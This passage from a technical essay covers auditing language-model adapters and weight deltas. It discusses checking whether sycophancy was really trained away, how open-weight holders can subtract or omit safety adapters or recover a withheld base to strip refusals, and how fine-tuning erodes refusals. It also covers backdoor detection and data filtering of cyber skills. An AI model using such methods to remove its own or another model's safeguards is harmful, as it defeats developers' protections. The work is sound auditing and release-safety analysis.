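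The classifier failed completely on adapters that Paul built from activation directions, rating every one as healthier than every adapter from preference training. The activation-direction adapters made the model produce incoherent text, so they are poor evidence of how the classifier would handle a working adapter made another way. Still, the result is a reason not to trust a classifier on adapters from an unfamiliar training method. Paul adds that making a properly sycophantic adapter by preference training would need new data, because no public dataset clearly separates agreeableness from honesty.

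Subtle attributes seem harder to read from an adapter's weights than ability. Han and colleagues used the weights of language adapters to predict accuracy on a science test, with a correlation of 0.99. Their predictions of which emotions an adapter's training text expressed scored 61 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. They did not test merged adapters, in which the traits of several training runs overlap.

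In *Weight Oracles* (2026), a language model reads another network's weights directly. On the same kind of scale, the model scored 93 on one type of unseen backdoor and 81 on a wider range. The networks it read were tiny, and the paper notes that the model detects statistical signs that accompany a backdoor, not the backdoor's mechanism.

### Has a removed trait really gone?

There is little evidence on this question. Most audit studies test whether a method can find an installed trait, but few then remove the trait and test whether the method can detect the removal. The closest results come from models trained to forget a subject, but those models learned to suppress knowledge, not a disposition. What an auditor can establish therefore depends mostly on how the owner removed the trait.

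If the owner detached an adapter, the auditor needs only a checksum to confirm that the remaining weights match the base exactly. If they do, the model passes all five tests of clean removal, including those for unusual prompts and relearning. Running a describing adapter in this case wouldn't help and might mislead the auditor by reporting traits that the base doesn't have.

If the owner subtracted a folded adapter, the auditor can compare the resulting weights with the base model's entry by entry. Differences no larger than rounding error suggest that the subtraction was complete, and the auditor can confirm that they have little effect by comparing the two models' output probabilities. If the owner subtracted only 80% of the delta τ, 0.2τ remains. Its cosine similarity to τ is still 1, because cosine ignores length, so the auditor has to measure the size of the remaining delta as well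 as its direction.

If the owner instead subtracts a trait that the base model already had, the difference from the base is −λτ. An auditor can tell from this what the owner did, but has to test behaviour to find out whether the trait became weaker without damage to other abilities. Singular-vector monitoring can't distinguish this edit from adding the trait, because τ and −τ have the same output directions apart from sign. Cosine similarity to a known delta can, since it would be close to −1.

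Training a trait away leaves the most uncertainty, because the weights differ from the base whether or not the trait is gone, and none of the methods above directly separates a suppressed trait from an absent one. The auditor can compare the model's behaviour, output probabilities and relearning speed with those of a suitable reference model. A clear difference can show that some of the trait remains, but matching results apply only to the prompts and training data the auditor tried.

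### An example: sycophancy added and trained away

Suppose a company trains a sycophancy adapter for a public chat model and merges it into the model's weights. After complaints, it trains the model on conversations in which the assistant politely corrects users, and announces that the sycophancy is gone. The auditor has the public base model, the final model and the original adapter file.

The auditor first subtracts the base from the final model. The result is D = τ_1 + τ_2, where τ_1 is the sycophancy delta and τ_2 comes from the corrective training. To allow for rounding, the auditor folds the adapter into a fresh copy of the base, in the company's number format, and uses the change this makes as τ_1. The share of the old delta still present in the weights is then

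p = D·τ_1 / ‖τ_1‖²

If τ_1 has length 1, τ_2 has length 0.6 and their cosine similarity is −0.2, then p = 1 + 0.6 × (−0.2) = 0.88. The corrective training reversed only 12% of the old change along that change's direction. The weights have therefore not returned to the base, which gives the auditor reason to look further. The model may still have stopped being sycophantic, because a small change elsewhere can stop a behaviour.

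Some of the usual tools give results that are hard to interpret here. Singular vectors of D may respond strongly to prompts in which a user states a mistaken belief, but both flattering and corrective training would produce such directions. On unrelated text, the average effects of τ_1 and τ_2 might largely cancel, so a weak trace wouldn't be reassuring. A describing adapter might report sycophancy because many of the models in its training data were sycophantic. The auditor would have to ask the base model the same questions and count only reports of sycophancy in excess of the base model's rate.

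Behavioural tests are more informative than weight differences. The auditor asks factual questions with and without a user's mistaken belief and compares how often the final model and the base model give in to it. If the base model gives in 6% of the time, the auditor needs roughly 1,200 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 9%. The questions should include some where the user is right, because corrective training may have taught the model to contradict users even then.

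An auditor can also use the adapter file to find prompts that resemble the lost training data. The auditor attaches the adapter to the base model and tries many kinds of conversation, such as ones about poems, business plans and medical worries. The auditor then tries the final model on the kinds where the adapter increased flattery most. If the final model flatters poets more than the base model does, the company's claim is false, whatever the average score. If it doesn't, a cue that the auditor never tried could still bring the trait back.

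The final model's output probabilities should differ from the base model's even if no sycophancy remains, because the corrective training changed its manner. The auditor therefore needs a control model that had the corrective training but was never trained to be sycophantic. If the company shares the corrective data, the auditor can make this control by training a fresh copy of the base on them. If the final model gives flattering replies a higher probability than the control does, some of the sycophancy training probably remains.

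In the last test, the auditor tries to make the final model sycophantic again by training it and the control on the same new flattering conversations, ideally written in a different style from the originals. The two models should start with similar rates of sycophancy, and the auditor should repeat the runs with different random seeds. If the control reaches a set level of sycophancy after 60 training steps and the final model after 20, the trait left a trace that the behavioural tests did not detect. The company could then discard the final model and release the control, which already has the corrective training and was never sycophantic.

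## Consequences for open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Users can then fold in adapters, subtract deltas or retrain the model, just as the original developer can. This makes separable traits useful to some people and risky in the hands of others. The argument has three premises:

1. Anyone who holds a model's weights can add or subtract any delta.
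2. If a trait separates cleanly from the rest of the model, a holder can remove it without losing anything else.
3. Refusing harmful requests is a trait in the same sense as extraversion or sycophancy.

It follows that the property that lets a user undo a bad persona also lets a user undo a safety adapter.

### Control over the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can apply any delta to them. A company that runs a model on its own servers chooses which weights to use for each request and can withdraw the model if people misuse it, but it has no such control over copies that people have already downloaded.

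A model's size limits how many people can use this freedom. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights. These would occupy 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. Few people have the hardware to run such a model, and fewer can train it. But one capable group can edit the model and publish the result for everyone else. Ma and colleagues got their uncensored deltas from such public copies.

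### Removing a trait, cleanly or not

A trait can be separable even if users don't have the delta that would remove it. If the developer publishes a safety adapter as a separate file, users can leave it out. If the developer merges the adapter into the model but the base is public, users can use the base instead. Returning to the base undoes the change completely, even if it altered every weight. Users have to estimate the delta only when the developer withholds the base.

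Refusal that is hard to separate from a model's other abilities can still be easy to remove for someone who accepts some damage to those abilities. A person who wants help with a harmful request may not care that the model has become slightly worse at mathematics. A user who wants to undo a persona usually wants the original model back, so all five tests of clean removal matter to them. Entangled traits may therefore cause more trouble for honest users than for dishonest ones.

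Like a personality trait, refusal is a tendency across many prompts that deltas can strengthen or weaken. It may be easier to isolate than a trait such as extraversion, because a refusal often shows in the first few words, while extraversion affects every sentence. The sparse carriers of Lin and colleagues kept much more of refusal than of style. However, a developer could make refusal harder to separate than a persona by publishing the persona as a compact adapter and spreading refusal widely through the weights.

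### Safety trained in from the start

One reply is that the argument applies only to safety added late in training. If a developer teaches refusal throughout training, no earlier version without it exists to go back to. Later skills also develop in a model that already refuses, so removing the refusals might damage those skills.

This is plausible, but the length of training doesn't determine how a model represents a behaviour. Glass and colleagues removed most refusals from chat models with a weight edit, even though the models had learned to refuse through their developers' safety training. The developers probably taught most of those refusals after pretraining, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a model learned to refuse from the beginning of training.

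A direct test would be to train two models on the same text and the same refusals, with the refusals spread throughout training for one model and saved for the end for the other. Testers with equal budgets would then tamper with both models and compare how much refusal and general ability each retained.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds no tampering evaluations in the technical reports for most leading open-weight models. It identifies only one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. Short tests may also overstate how well defences against malicious fine-tuning work, since *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that these defences erode as training continues.

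### How small a safety delta can be

Training a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests often makes it worse at reasoning, a loss that researchers call the safety tax. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found that training only a low-rank delta (LoRA) largely avoids this loss. They trained three reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on harmful requests paired with refusals. Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but worse at mathematics, science and programming. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level, with slight drops on some tests and gains on others.

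A delta of rank 1 was enough. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, such a delta has 8,192 numbers, about 0.05% as many as the matrix. Full fine-tuning changed the weights in many more directions. The stable rank of its changes, a rough count of the directions that carry most of a change, was about 40 to 100 in most layers of the largest model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman think these extra changes cause the harm to reasoning.

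They support this with a simplified linear model, in which the damage to an existing ability is roughly proportional to

(rank used − rank needed) / dimension of the existing ability

The formula suggests that LoRA should work less well when the ability to be preserved is simpler. If refusal needs a rank of 1 and the developer uses 9, for example, the surplus of 8 would do ten times as much damage to an ability that depends on 80 independent directions as to one that depends on 800. Consistent with this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA lost its advantage in models trained to follow instructions rather than to reason, so the recipe may not suit ordinary chat models.

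These results show that a very small delta can make a model refuse direct requests. The tests didn't include jailbreaks, so they don't show whether the refusals would withstand them. Other models' refusals may not depend on so small a change. A developer's full safety training may teach the same behaviour in several overlapping ways, and undoing one would leave the others.

### Refusals lost by accident

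Users can also weaken refusals without meaning to. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make aligned chat models less safe even when users intend no harm. Xue and Mirzasoleiman cite several later studies that found the same effect when models are trained to reason, although the training data are often carefully selected and unlikely to contain anything unsafe. They add that learning to reason usually takes longer training and larger weight changes than learning to follow instructions, so defences that restrict weight changes are often ineffective.

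More recent evidence suggests that this loss is common but not inevitable. Ma and colleagues found that merging in a delta from general instruction data weakened refusal, while Glass and colleagues found that their supervised training slightly increased it in unedited chat models. The effect seems to depend on the model and on which behaviours the data reinforce. *TamperBench* (2026) makes such comparisons easier by testing 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering, including both harmless and hostile fine-tuning.

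Honest users can protect themselves with fairly little effort. Bianchi and colleagues found in 2023 that adding a few hundred safety examples to instruction data can make the resulting model safer, but this does not stop users who want to remove the refusals.

### Recovering a withheld base

A developer might withhold the base and publish only versions with safety training folded in. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that this can fail if there are several such versions. Suppose each version comes from the same base and has its own LoRA adapter folded in. For one weight matrix, version i is then

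W_i = W + M_i

where W is the withheld matrix and M_i is a low-rank change. Their method looks for a single W that leaves only a low-rank remainder in every version. Two versions are not enough, because the difference between them mixes both changes and many ways of dividing it fit equally well. Further versions rule out more of these possibilities. The method uses no training data and never runs the model.

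Horwitz and colleagues tested recovering a base model's weights from its fine-tuned versions. They used image models and Mistral-7B, whose base is public, so they could check the recovered weights against the originals. With 12 fine-tuned versions of Mistral, the typical error per weight was about 6 × 10⁻⁹, compared with about 5 × 10⁻⁵ if one of those versions was simply taken as the estimate. They also recovered the base from eight versions that had gone through preference training, and the recovered model gave answers very similar to the original's.

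The recovery method assumes that all the versions share one base model and use LoRA at the same rank, and that whoever attempts the recovery knows this rank. Rounding would probably make the recovery less exact, since storing the merged weights in bfloat16 can shift a weight near 0.01 by up to 0.00003. In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no family of foundation models whose developer had aligned several versions with LoRA, so they were describing a future risk more than a present one.

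The method also removes only the changes that differ between versions, so anything all the versions share stays in W. If a developer merges one safety adapter into the base and builds every version on that safer model, the recovered W includes the safety adapter. The risk is greater when a developer withholds an unsafe base and gives each version its own low-rank safety training.

*Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) later used adapter weights to estimate how many images an image generator was fine-tuned on. Horwitz and colleagues thought recovering a base from fully fine-tuned models was probably the hardest case, and it seems to remain an open problem. They knew of no defence against their own method, which could also help an honest owner who has lost the base file and wants to undo a persona.

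### Checking public adapters

Most users who combine traits will download adapters that other people made. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, found that some of these files are not what they appear to be. They collected adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To pass their checks, an adapter had to name exactly that model as its base in its configuration file, and the overall size of its delta (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) had to exceed 1.0.

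Two adapters failed. One, described as a programming adapter, had a delta of size 0.02 and changed almost nothing. The other's web page listed it as suitable for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named Llama 3. Aharon and colleagues then merged different sets of adapters at full strength and measured accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

| Adapters merged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7% |
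| Four that passed | 61.5% |
| Those four and the near-empty one | 61.2% |
| Those four and the wrong-base one | 38.1% |
| Two that passed and both that failed | 49.1% |

The loss from merging was 9.2 points with the four sound adapters and 21.7 points when the two faulty ones replaced two of them. Aharon and colleagues summarise this as inflating measured interference by about 10 points. The wrong-base adapter caused nearly all of the increase. A researcher who skipped the checks could have blamed the merging method, although a more careful method gained only 2 or 3 points.

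It is less certain that the wrong base was the reason. That adapter's delta had a size of 46, almost three times that of the largest sound adapter, so it might have done similar damage to Llama 3, the model it was made for. Running it on that model would test this. Aharon and colleagues also rejected two of four Mistral adapters for naming the wrong version, but didn't merge them, so those two adapters provide no further evidence.

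In a random sample of 80 adapters from searches for two popular models, 62 loaded and only six passed both checks. Of those that loaded, 41 named a different base and 11 had very small deltas. Someone who picks an adapter from the search results will therefore often get one made for another model. Many of the 41 probably work well on the base they name, so these results don't mean that most public adapters are defective.

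The size check needs more care with traits. One sound adapter with a size of only 1.07 still lowered the mathematics score by 5.3 points when used alone, so a delta just below the threshold may also matter. Comparing the adapted model's outputs with the base model's is a useful second check. On ten short prompts, the near-empty adapter never changed the most likely next word fragment. This comparison didn't detect the wrong-base adapter, whose effect looked like that of the sound ones. Neither check shows whether an adapter is harmful, which requires behavioural tests.

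### Leaving material out of training

A model that refuses a task keeps the ability to do it. A developer can instead try to prevent the model from learning the ability, as Moonshot did with cyberattacks for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training text and the practice environments for reinforcement learning. It wanted to keep the model's general programming skill without extending what open-weight models can do in cyberattacks.

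Moonshot's cuts to K3.1 Pro's hacking skills had a modest effect. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The cuts therefore doubled the share of tasks the model failed. But its predecessor K3 had solved only 33.3%, so about five sixths of the improvement remained. The released model scored below DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash (85.7%).

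This was only a partial test of the approach, because K3.1 Pro is built on K3 and, as Maier explains, differs mainly in its later training. Its weights already contained whatever K3 had learned about attacks. Practice at programming and long tasks probably also improved the model's hacking, even without examples of attacks. Leaving the material out of pretraining as well might have had a larger effect.

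Kimi K3's refusals offered little protection even when nobody had removed a safety delta. The British and American government bodies that test AI models, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), jointly assessed its cyber capabilities. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that they found its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

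Leaving material out of training helps because no delta can uncover an ability the model never learned. A user would have to teach it, which takes data, skill and computing power. The protection is weaker if the model needs little further training, which may be true of one that already solves 81% of the tasks. Moonshot could measure this by retraining the released model on the removed material and recording how soon it reached 90.5%.

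Removing training data also makes a model less useful to honest users. People who defend computer systems need to find flaws in their own software, and they can't restore the missing skill by detaching an adapter file. Data removal is also hard to apply to dispositions such as flattery. A developer can search for documents about cyberattacks, but examples of flattery are scattered through ordinary conversation, and a model may learn to flatter because users reward it. Data removal therefore suits dangerous abilities learned from recognisable documents, while adapters suit manners that users should be free to change.

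### What a reversible release needs

A developer who releases a chat model with a warm persona and wants users to be able to remove the persona should provide the adapter as a separate file, even if they also offer a faster version with the adapter merged into the base model. The release should identify the base model by checksum as well as name, since "Llama 3" and "Llama 3.1" are easy to confuse. If the base model is not already public, the developer has to publish it too.

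If the model combines several adapters, users need each one, the merge method and the exact coefficients. When Aharon and colleagues merged four sound adapters, halving all the coefficients brought mathematics accuracy back to 70.5%, almost the score without adapters. Accuracy on a programming test was 62.8% without adapters, 44.5% with all four at full strength and 56.1% at half strength. Someone who knew only which adapters the developer had used couldn't predict these results or rebuild the model.

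The developer also has to test the combination that users will run, and publish the results for the base and for each adapter alone. Otherwise users can't tell whether a fault comes from the merge or from a weak adapter. For instance, the mathematics adapter in that merge lowered GSM8K accuracy by 4.7 points on its own. The tests should cover harmless and harmful requests, and attacks tuned to the merged model. Anyone can then rebuild the model from its parts, compare it with the published version and repeat the tests.

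Publishing a base model with a separate safety adapter also gives every user an easy way to run the model without the adapter. The developer should therefore judge the release by how the base model behaves alone. If the base model would be too dangerous to publish, adding a removable adapter that makes it refuse harmful requests doesn't make the release safe. The developer would have to remove the dangerous ability more thoroughly or keep the weights private.
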